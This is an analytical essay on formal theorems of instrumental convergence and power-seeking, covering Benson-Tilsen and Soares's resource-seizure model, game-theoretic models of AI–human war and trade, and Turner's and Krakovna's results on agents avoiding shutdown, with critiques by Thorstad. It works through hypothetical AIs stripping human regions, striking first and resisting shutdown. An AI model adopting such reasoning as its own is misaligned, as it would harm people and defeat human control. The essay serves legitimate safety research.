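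Robert Merton (1971) notes that constant relative risk aversion leads to explicit rules for the best portfolio. In the standard case, where the risky asset's expected return and volatility are constant, the share of wealth to put into it is

$$\text{risky share} = \frac{\text{excess return}}{R \times \text{volatility}^2}.$$

The excess return is how much more the risky asset is expected to earn than the safe one. With an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent a year, the share is 0.05 / (0.04 × *R*), or 1.25 / *R*. At *R* = 1 it is 125 per cent, so the investor borrows a quarter of their wealth to buy more of the risky asset. At *R* = 5 it is 25 per cent. The horizon does not appear in the formula, so these two investors will hold different portfolios however long they invest, even though both want only money.

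Investors whose risk aversion changes with wealth may still converge on the same portfolio. Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, proved that an investor's best policy approaches a limit as the horizon lengthens only if their relative risk aversion approaches a limit as wealth rises. The converse also holds, with some important qualifications. Over a long period, wealth tends to grow so large that only the investor's attitude to risk at high wealth matters. Two investors therefore converge on the same portfolio only if their attitudes to risk at high wealth agree.

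Consider someone who has 100, must finish with at least 50, and has the utility function ln(*w* − 50). Their relative risk aversion is *w* / (*w* − 50), which is 2 at their present wealth and about 1.05 at a wealth of 1,000. Their best policy is to set aside enough of the safe asset to grow to 50 by the end, and to invest the rest as an investor with *R* = 1 would. If the safe asset earns 3 per cent a year, they should put about 79 per cent of their wealth into the risky asset with ten years to go, and about 122 per cent with a hundred years to go. An investor with *R* = 1 would put in 125 per cent at either horizon, so the two portfolios are close at a hundred years but not at ten. *Portfolio turnpikes* (Dybvig, Rogers and Back, 1999) proved a more general version of the theorem and criticised the whole literature on the same grounds, that convergence often takes too long to be relevant.

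### A goal's content and its shape

A goal's content is what the goal is about, such as paperclips, diamonds or a steady income. Its shape is how the value of an outcome depends on amount, timing and risk, and includes the agent's patience, its attitude to risk and any ceiling on what it wants. Under the right conditions, the best way to grow does not depend on the goal's content, but it usually depends on its shape. Patience makes no difference in Fisher's theorem only because agents can borrow and lend, Radner assumes that there are no ceilings, and investors who differ in risk aversion can keep investing differently for ever.

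An agent's attitude to risk can even determine whether it tries to gain resources at all. Suppose an agent can take a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of multiplying its holdings by ten and a 40 per cent chance of leaving it with a tenth of them. If its risk aversion, *R*, is 1, the gamble is as good as multiplying its holdings by about 1.6 for certain, so it accepts. If *R* is 5, the gamble is as bad as losing about seven-eighths of its holdings for certain, so it declines. These answers are the same whether the holdings will become paperclips or diamonds. Two paperclip makers can therefore choose differently because their attitudes to risk differ, just as differences in patience led to different choices in the doubling model.

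The paperclip maximiser in the usual examples is an extreme case. It values every paperclip equally, so its relative risk aversion is zero. As *R* approaches zero, the risky share in the formula grows without limit, and the agent would borrow as much as anyone would lend it. Its goal also has no upper bound. Much of its drive to acquire resources comes from these two assumptions, not from anything about paperclips.

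An observer trying to predict how an AI will accumulate resources therefore needs to know how patient it is, how it treats risk and whether there is a point beyond which it has no use for more, but may gain little from knowing whether it wants paperclips or diamonds. The orthogonality thesis doesn't narrow down these traits, since it allows goals with any combination of them, but competition might favour some over others. In a standard model of households that discount the future at different rates, the most patient ones end up owning all the capital. If AIs competed in a similar way, patient AIs could end up with most of the resources even if most AIs were impatient.

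The aim matters again when an agent values the resources themselves. Khan and Piazza prove turnpike results for a forest planner who must eventually hand the forest on in a required state. Given enough time, even a planner who has to return the forest exactly as it was would rearrange it for the highest sustainable yield of timber and restore it near the end. But they remark that a forest, unlike ordinary capital, is "desirable in itself". A planner who cared about the old trees now standing would have a reason not to cut them down, and replanting later would not make up for the loss.

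## A proof that an agent takes resources from regions it does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) asked what an agent would do to a part of the world whose condition does not matter to it. They wanted to formalise the claims of Omohundro and Bostrom mathematically, and concluded that under very general assumptions rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". Their theorems, which are short and by their own account not difficult, prove a narrower claim than this.

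### Regions, resources and strategies

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state at each time step. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and decides which of its resources to commit there. Some actions require resources, but every region offers at least one that does not. An action changes the state of its region and determines which resources the agent gets back. Uncommitted resources carry over to the next step.

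Resources include energy, matter and any technology that makes new actions possible, such as turning ore into steel. The model can represent space travel by making the agent's actions in distant regions ineffective until it has spent the resources needed to get there.

The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and adds these up:

$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n).$$

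A strategy lists the agent's actions and the resources it commits at every step. A strategy is feasible if the agent always has the required resources. The agent follows a feasible strategy with the highest total utility, and several strategies may tie.

The theorems use four definitions:

- The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region.
- A *null action* gives the agent no resource beyond those it committed.
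- A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region, each of which returns everything the agent committed to it, and at least one of which yields something extra.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to begin with.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch" because they eventually return the energy spent on making them. But the formal definition requires each action to return its inputs by the next step, so solar panels qualify only if they return that energy within one step.

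### What the theorems prove

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region containing a cheap lunch. If some optimal strategy leaves idle the resources that the cheap lunch needs, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region. To prove this, suppose the original optimal strategy has only null actions there. Replacing them with the cheap lunch changes nothing in the other regions, because the lunch uses only idle resources and returns them all. The agent does not care what happens in the region itself, so its total utility stays the same and the new strategy is also optimal.

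This shows only that an agent with no use for the extra resources does equally well whether it takes them or leaves them. Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Theorem 2 breaks the tie by assuming that the resources are useful. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one. Suppose that a cheap lunch here would supply what the agent needs for a plan worth more than *u* elsewhere. Then *all* optimal strategies include a non-null action in this region. If *c* is the constant utility that the agent assigns to the region, the proof is one line:

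$$U(\text{plan using the lunch}) \;>\; u + c \;\geq\; U(\text{any plan that takes nothing here}).$$

A plan that takes nothing from the region therefore cannot be optimal.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the plan that uses the lunch is worth more than *u* + Δ elsewhere, all optimal strategies again include a non-null action in the region. The proof shows that this plan has higher total utility than a plan that takes nothing, even if the first leaves the region in its worst state and the second leaves it in its best.

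Benson-Tilsen and Soares interpret Theorem 3 as partly confirming Omohundro's thesis, and add that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources in this way. But none of the theorems establishes how many agents or goals this applies to. Each concerns a single utility function and assumes that the resources are easy to get, and the second and third also assume that they are useful. A single non-null action is enough to satisfy the conclusion, so an agent that took one log from a forest and never came back would conform to all three theorems.

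### The Bit Universe

The claim that an agent would take nearly everything comes from an example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered matter). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

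Suppose the agent's own region holds four 0s, and the agent scores 1 point for each 0 it changes to a 1. Another region holds four 1s that the agent does not care about. Using only its own region, the agent can burn two 0s and use the energy to change the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the four 1s in the other region instead, it can change all four of its 0s and score 4. By Theorem 2, every optimal strategy takes something from the other region, and in this example the agent must burn all four 1s there to score 4.

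The general result has a similar proof. Suppose a strategy leaves two bits unburnt in a region the agent doesn't care about, while a 0 remains in a region it does care about. The agent could have burnt one of the two bits to change that 0 to a 1, so the strategy was not optimal. If no such 0 remains because the agent burnt some for energy, it could have burnt the bits it doesn't care about instead. So as long as the other regions start with enough 0s, an optimal agent burns every bit in the region it doesn't care about, or all but one.

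If the agent values each 1 in the other region at *w*, sparing that region gives a score of 2 + 4*w*, and burning all of it gives 4. Burning two of the bits gives 3 + 2*w*, which is never higher than both of the other scores. The agent therefore spares the region if *w* is above 1/2 and burns it if *w* is below 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 because the agent has to burn two bits in the other region to raise the score from its own region by one.

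Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. The most the agent can get elsewhere without taking anything is *u* = 2, the plan that burns the other region is worth 4 elsewhere, and Δ is 4*w*. The condition 4 > 2 + 4*w* holds when *w* is below 1/2. The thresholds match exactly because burning everything takes the other region from its best state to its worst. If that region held eight 1s, Δ would be 8*w*, and the theorem's guarantee that the agent takes resources would hold only for *w* below 1/4. The agent would still take four of the eight bits at any positive *w* below 1/2 and leave the other four alone.

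Benson-Tilsen and Soares write of the Bit Universe that "whatever A's values are, it does not leave region *h* alone", where A is the agent and *h* is the region where people live. The example with *w* above 1/2 is an exception, because the region started in the state that the agent liked best. Their point is better illustrated by a region that starts as 1010, inhabited by people who want to keep that pattern:

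| Value of each 1 in the people's region | Final state of the region |
|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX |
| 0.75 | 1X1X |
| 2 | 1111 |

The agent's own region again starts with four 0s. An agent that is indifferent to the people's region burns everything in it. An agent that values the people's 1s slightly less than its own keeps those 1s and burns the 0s. An agent that values the people's 1s twice as much as its own burns part of its own region to "improve" theirs. The people lose their pattern in all three cases.

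### Whether a powerful agent would go elsewhere

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant in the universe that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it may be easier to cool computers in space and to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt. But an agent that can do those things could also strip the Earth. To show that it wouldn't, they argue, one would have to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by also stripping the Earth.

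They find this hard to believe, because people have so readily drawn a surplus from the biosphere. By their figures, an average square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds on the order of 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Burning all the life on a plot of land would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunshine. An agent that wanted energy would value the land mainly as a place to collect sunlight.

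The reply is correct about an agent that is indifferent to people and can act everywhere at once. The existence of richer places does not by itself make the Earth not worth taking, but it can if the agent's means are limited. If an agent's only mining robot can bring in 100 units a day from an asteroid or 10 from a forest, the agent loses 90 units for each day it sends the robot to the forest. The forest is therefore not a cheap lunch that fits the agent's best plan, though it may become one once the agent has more robots than asteroids.

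How much the agent stands to gain also matters. If a region's resources would add little to what the agent can do elsewhere, caring even slightly about the region can be enough that Theorem 3 no longer guarantees the agent will take them. An agent that can collect the Sun's energy might gain little from living things, for example, because the Sun radiates more energy in a thousandth of a second than all the living matter on land contains. MIRI's *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement of the result, states that agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that those resources are worth more than the resources used to extract them.

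### Trade or seizure

Two earlier writers argued that a powerful AI would deal fairly with people out of self-interest. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that AIs would behave ethically to gain from trade and comparative advantage, which lets two parties profit by specialising even if one is better at everything. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal.

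Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only while trading gets it more than seizing resources would. They think Waser is right as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent that no one could stop from rearranging the human region would do so if that brought in more resources.

The theorems do not show that seizure is better than trade. Giving a town steel in exchange for copper is a non-null action, because the agent gains a resource it did not commit. An agent that traded for everything it used could therefore satisfy all three theorems. Whether it trades or seizes depends on the net gain from each. Suppose trade with the town brings an AI a net 5 units of energy a day, while covering the town with solar panels would bring in 50 units a day after the AI used 900 units to overcome resistance. Seizure would yield more in total after 20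 days. If the resistance did enough lasting damage to cut the solar yield to 4 units a day, trade would always be better.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a game-theoretic case for trade. It begins with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack the other or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have been better off if both had held back.

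Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Courts could then enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side and the two sides can keep trading, then after 1,667 rounds each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human societies, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today.

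They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. This is true only of a sufficiently patient agent. With a discount factor γ per round, trading for ever is worth

$$3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\gamma},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At γ = 0.999 it comes to 3,000, and no number of extra rounds makes up the difference. If the two sides trade many times a day, though, very little time passes between rounds and γ could easily be high enough.

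A more serious difficulty is that the game counts the gains from trade repeatedly but the gains from an attack only once. In the town example, seizure also brings in energy every day, so a long future favours seizure. The 5,000 would have to include everything the attacker could ever produce with what it took. Contract rights for AIs can make peace stable, but only if each side trusts the other to keep it. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading.

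Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), examines that trust with a standard model of bargaining. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a share *d* of the pot. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the humans. Both prefer a peaceful split to war if the AI's share lies between

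$$p(1-d) \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-p)(1-d).$$

If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, both sides do better than war under any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total. The width of this range always equals *d*, the share that war would destroy.

A peaceful bargain can still leave people with very little. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2 per cent of the resources at stake, it will not accept less than about 97 per cent of them, which leaves people with at most about 3 per cent.

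Goldstein argues that the two sides may fail to reach a bargain even when it would benefit both. One reason is that they may disagree about who would win a war, which is likely when AI capabilities are hard to measure and no such war has ever happened. Suppose *d* is 0.2, the AI puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, and the humans put theirs at 70 per cent. The AI will insist on at least 0.64 of the pot and the humans on at least 0.56, which together exceed the whole pot.

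Another reason for conflict is that AIs are likely to grow stronger. Suppose the humans and the AI are equally likely to win a fight today, but the AI's chance rises to 90 per cent before ten further rounds of bargaining. If they fight now, and the winner keeps the 80 per cent of the pot that remains in every round, the humans can expect 0.4 of a pot in each of the 11 rounds, or 4.4 in total. If they make peace, the humans can get at most the whole pot today and 0.28 in each later round, because the AI could get 0.72 by fighting. Their total is then at most 3.8. The AI might promise more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, so the humans do better by attacking now. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

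These results complicate the rule that an agent trades while trade yields more than seizure. An agent may attack even when lasting trade would be worth more to it, because it cannot rely on the other side. There is less disagreement about the most powerful systems. Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to AIs of roughly human power, within wide margins, and grant that much stronger ones might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Goldstein similarly excludes AIs vastly stronger than humans, comparing that case to people stepping on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein do expect comparative advantage to keep human labour useful long after AIs surpass people at every task. That would make trade profitable, but not necessarily more profitable than using the land and energy that people live on.

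### What the model assumes

In the regional model, the state of each region depends only on its previous state and on what the agent does there, and the agent can lose only resources that it has committed. An attack on a town can therefore fail, but the survivors cannot bomb the agent's factories in another region. This assumption makes seizure more attractive to the agent, and it would be least accurate for an AI about as powerful as humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that sharply separate regions are unrealistic. They also note that the model can handle other agents only if the first agent has some general way of predicting their responses.

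The agent also knows exactly what each action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe this as close to assuming omniscience, and concede that the model gives little information about which strategies a limited system would find. They argue that a powerful system that only approximates maximisation would probably still strip a region if it could work out how. Their argument is reasonable when stripping is safe and profitable. But a system unsure whether an attack would succeed has to weigh the chance of failure, which the theorems leave out.

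The results also depend on literal maximisation. In the Bit Universe, an agent that accepts any score of at least 2 does not need to touch the other region, but it has no reason to spare it either, since a score of 4 is also acceptable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the related point that an agent that settles for "good enough" might reach its target by building a powerful maximiser.

Finally, the agent is not part of the world it acts on. It has no body that anyone could damage and no processors that need power, so the model can represent self-preservation and self-improvement only through ad hoc additions. The agent also does not have to store, maintain or defend the resources it takes, as a real AI would, so extra resources can never make it worse off.

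### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, but does not think it took a theorem to establish this. Thorstad cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The argument for catastrophic risk is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people to some extent. (A shorter version published in 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, leaves out the regional model and directs some of the same objections at later theorems.)

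Theorem 3 does cover agents that care, but Thorstad argues that it shows only that they will sometimes move resources from one region to another when the gain is large enough. Most decision-makers do this, and often they should. The worrying claim is that a superintelligent agent would probably face, and accept, a trade-off that led it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad is right that this does not follow, because the theorem takes as inputs how much the agent cares about the human region and how much it could gain elsewhere, and cannot show how large either would be in reality.

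In the Bit Universe the weights come from outside, presumably from the agent's designers. Thorstad suggests that the designers could give the human region a high weight, so that resources would flow into it. This works for the region full of 1s, which any weight above 1/2 protects. It fails for the people who wanted to keep 1010, since a weight of 2 led the agent to overwrite their pattern. A high weight helps people only if the agent values the same things about their region as they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that an AI's preferences would be independent of human ones, and Thorstad correctly points out that the theorems don't support this assumption.

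Thorstad also objects that the model combines great skill with very crude values, although an agent clever enough to defeat humanity might be clever enough to understand why it shouldn't. The theorems do not require crude values, because an agent's utility for a region can depend on the region's state in any way. But they do exclude an agent that objects to the act of taking. Utility in the model depends only on how each region ends up, so the agent cannot have a preference such as "do not rob people, even if the result would be better". Moral philosophers have developed many such constraints, and Thorstad sees no reason why designers could not borrow them, or make the agent averse to risk.

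One of Thorstad's simpler proposals is to have the agent estimate the probability *q* that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by *q*. In the original example, an indifferent agent scores 2 by sparing the other region and 4 by burning it. If *q* is 1 for sparing the region and 0.4 for burning it, burning is worth only 1.6 and the agent spares it. But if burning allowed a score of 4,000, it would still be worth 1,600 after the penalty, and the agent would burn the region. Thorstad's alternative is to have the agent ignore every act for which *q* falls below a fixed threshold, so that no gain can justify such an act. Either way, the protection depends on how accurately the agent estimates *q*.

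## Theorems that count how many goals favour power

The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not show how many goals favour taking resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this by fixing an environment, varying the agent's goal, and asking which actions are best for most possible goals.

### Markov decision processes

The environment in these theorems is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step.

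Turner and colleagues treat the reward function as the agent's goal and vary it while keeping everything else fixed. In Pac-Man, for example, they keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the usual score with other ways of rewarding the game's screens, and ask what the best play would be under each.

Their main example has two rooms and a shutdown state. From its starting point, the agent can shut down for ever, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never leave the room it enters. Each room has an upper and a lower position. In the right room, the agent can stay in either position indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower position, but if it moves to the upper one it must return at the next step.

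A visit distribution records how often a policy π takes the agent to each state *x*, with later visits discounted:

$$f^{\pi,s}(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = x \mid \pi,\, s_0 = s).$$

Suppose the agent is in the lower position of the left room and γ is 0.5. If it stays there, it makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to the lower position. If it alternates, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to the lower position and 2/3 to the upper. The value of a policy is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. The agent's options at a state are therefore the visit distributions it can produce from there. After shutdown, it can produce only one distribution.

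### Power as average attainable value

Let V*_R(*s*) be the highest total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state *s* if its reward function is *R*. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by averaging this over a probability distribution *D* of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

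Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, because the total could grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The lower position of the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, because the agent can settle in whichever position is better. The lower position of the left room comes in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can be in the upper position only every other step.

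This definition does not make power-seeking a tautology, because a state can be useful for many goals and useless for the agent's own. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, which gives access to three long-run outcomes, and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, which gives access to only two of them. Heading for the less powerful state is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the other route is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two outcomes available from both.

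Power also depends on the distribution *D*. If *D* puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only shutdown, shutdown has the most power of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way of counting that did not rely on any one distribution before they could say that one state "usually" has more power than another.

### Counting permutations

The theorems consider every way of shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states. For example, "going right is better than going left" holds for most reward functions if, whatever the starting function, at least as many shuffled versions favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues apply the same count to shuffled distributions of reward functions. An even split satisfies the definition, so "most" can mean as little as half.

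The two rooms illustrate the proof. If the left room is strictly better under some reward function, then exchanging the two rooms' rewards, position by position, makes the right room strictly better. The agent can do in the right room everything it could do in the left, so after the exchange the right room is worth at least what the left was worth before, and the left room is worth no more than the right was. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, so those favouring left are never in the majority. Because the right room also allows the agent to settle in the upper position, a strict majority favours going right in some sets of shuffled goals.

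Turner and colleagues prove this in general. If the options at state A include a relabelled copy of the options at state B, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. If the agent also cannot reach the same places by another route, an action that leads to the larger set of options is optimal for most reward functions.

Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, so the paper's main theorem concerns very patient agents, which maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the pattern of states it ends up repeating for ever. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and the patterns do not overlap in certain ways, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up in the larger set. These agents therefore tend not to settle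 for ever in any particular state, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of long-run patterns.

Randomness can prevent the sets from matching. Death leads to one certain ending, but if the ghosts move at random, a living player may be unable to guarantee any particular ending, and would then have no option that exactly matches death. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy.

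The theorem for patient agents also concerns where an agent ends up, not what it does at each step. Suppose a very patient driver can park in any of five places along a one-way street, the last of which is shutdown, and has independent random rewards for the five. The driver ends up in shutdown with probability 1/5, but passes the first place with probability 4/5, and so usually begins by permanently giving up an option. A paperclip maker also permanently gives up options when it turns steel into paperclips.

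### One choice among four states

A simpler case shows how these counts depend on the number of available states. An agent must settle permanently in shutdown or in one of three other states. Its rewards for the four states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4, whatever the shape of the distribution. With 99 other states, the probability falls to 1/100.

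Suppose instead that the three other states are the same room with a lamp at three different settings, and that the agent's goal doesn't depend on the lamp. Then there are only two draws, one for shutdown and one for the room, so shutdown is best with probability 1/2. The probability would be the same with 99 settings.

Counting permutations misses this. Suppose a goal assigns a reward of 5 to shutdown and 2 to the room at every lamp setting. Permuting these rewards produces three other goals, each of which assigns 5 to one lamp setting and 2 to everything else. Three of the four goals favour avoiding shutdown, but an agent with any of those three would care about the lamp, and by assumption no agent here does. The result therefore depends on which states the agents' goals distinguish. Tarsney argues more generally that results give only limited support to claims of instrumental convergence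 when they rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument does not require optimal agents. Their result covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability that the agent brings about each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if shuffling the parameter can turn every choice of A into a choice of B. If *n* different shuffles do this and never produce the same result twice, then at least *n* times as many parameters lead to B as to A. The proof matches each parameter that leads to A with *n* others that lead to B.

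In their simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so an agent that maximises utility dies in a third of the cases. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also dies a third of the time.

An agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 5 also dies a third of the time overall. In four of the six arrangements, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the agent dies half the time. In the other two, it never dies. The agent tends to survive here because more of the possible outcomes involve survival than death, not because of how hard it tries to get the best one.

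The agent must be able to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing its reward can't send it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well enough to beat the game, and changing its reward can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, which would explain why weak systems show little sign of seeking power.

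The theorem can also predict that an agent will usually die. A player in *Montezuma's Revenge* begins with five available actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. An agent whose goal concerns final outcomes will usually climb down, because that action leads to many more outcomes. But if the goal attaches rewards to the actions themselves, one of the other four is best in four cases out of five, and the agent dies. Turner and Tadepalli therefore regard agents that are retargetable over actions, not outcomes, as less worrying. They also exclude agents whose decisions are not retargetable at all, and say that power-seeking by an AI aligned with human interests need not be a concern.

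### Agents shaped by training

A count over all reward functions leaves out training, which is supposed to favour some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that training leaves open, meaning the reward functions under which everything the agent does in its training situations is optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

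Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. The agent receives the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect a state's reward repeatedly if it can keep returning to that state. They assume the agent cannot return from this new situation to any state it visited in training. Swapping rewards among the new states therefore does not change how the agent behaves in training, so the altered goal is still consistent with that training.

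Suppose that some goal makes shutdown optimal. The reward for shutdown must then be higher than the reward for any state that the agent could visit often enough. If the two rewards change places, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly, and shutdown is no longer optimal. With *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* partners that do not, so a share of at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

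of the goals favours carrying on. With three such states, this is three quarters.

A state qualifies only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. If the agent can settle in a state that takes *k* steps longer to reach than shutdown, the condition is

$$\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma} > 1.$$

For *k* = 3, this requires γ to be above about 0.68. As γ rises, more distant states qualify and the guaranteed majority grows.

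The proof also requires that rewards are never negative. If every state gave a negative reward, shutting down could be attractive, because the agent would receive that reward once instead of for ever. Krakovna and Kramar further assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent learns a goal in training, and that this goal is drawn at random from those compatible with training. They call for work on how likely these assumptions are to hold. The random draw is the most important assumption, because without it, the fact that most of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown would not imply that the agent will probably avoid it.

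### Shutdown and resources

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that the theorems concern shutdown more than the seizure of resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. A result about avoiding shutdown mainly answers people who say we could switch off a dangerous AI, so it presupposes that the AI is already doing something dangerous. An agent could also seek power, as the theorems define it, for a harmless purpose such as saving the whales.

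The best reply is that the mathematics applies beyond shutdown, because it compares smaller sets of outcomes with larger ones, and more resources often make more outcomes possible. Suppose an agent can keep its one block of metal or take two more, and must turn each block into one of four goods. With one block it has 4 possible outcomes, and with three blocks it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If its rewards for all 68 outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, taking the extra metal is best with probability 64/68, or about 94 per cent.

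This extends the counting argument to resources, but not to taking them from people. If the two extra blocks belong to someone and the agent gives some weight to leaving those blocks alone, its reward rises for all four outcomes in which it keeps to its own block. The rewards then no longer come from the same distribution, so the 94 per cent figure no longer follows. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. The theorems also do not show how much power an agent would seek, which matters a great deal to Thorstad's distinction between useful, pursued and catastrophically pursued goals.

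### Dreamland

For the next objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. The theorem on preserving options then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. Dreamland's states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

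Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If they say that an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, they can no longer rely on counting states, and it would matter much less that shutdown is a single state.

Suppose the choice among four states has 97 dream states in place of shutdown, with the other three states unchanged. If all 100 rewards are independent, a dream state is best with probability 97/100. The probability falls to 1/4 if goals treat the dream states alike but still distinguish the other three.

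In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner addresses a similar worry, that someone could reverse the theorem's prediction by describing Pac-Man's death as five googolplex different states. Turner argues that the number of states depends on how the task works and how the agent encodes its observations and actions, not on how someone chooses to describe the game, so a claim about that number can be false. If an agent really could distinguish that many ways of being dead, optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost.

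This deals with the objection that the count is arbitrary, but it leaves open how many of the available distinctions matter to the agent's goal. A robot's camera may produce millions of different images of one room, but few goals would depend on which one the robot sees. A defender could also argue that useful AIs will have goals about the outside world, such as making paperclips or profits. Such goals would treat all the sheep-counting states alike but distinguish many states outside Dreamland, so most of them would favour staying out. That is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about AIs' goals, which the permutation theorems were meant to avoid.

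### Permuted goals and actual goals

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own goal, not on permutations of it. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3, both positions in the left room a value of 2 and both positions in the right room a value of 1. It will shut down, however many permutations of those values would lead it to do something else. The count is worrying only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those permutations instead.

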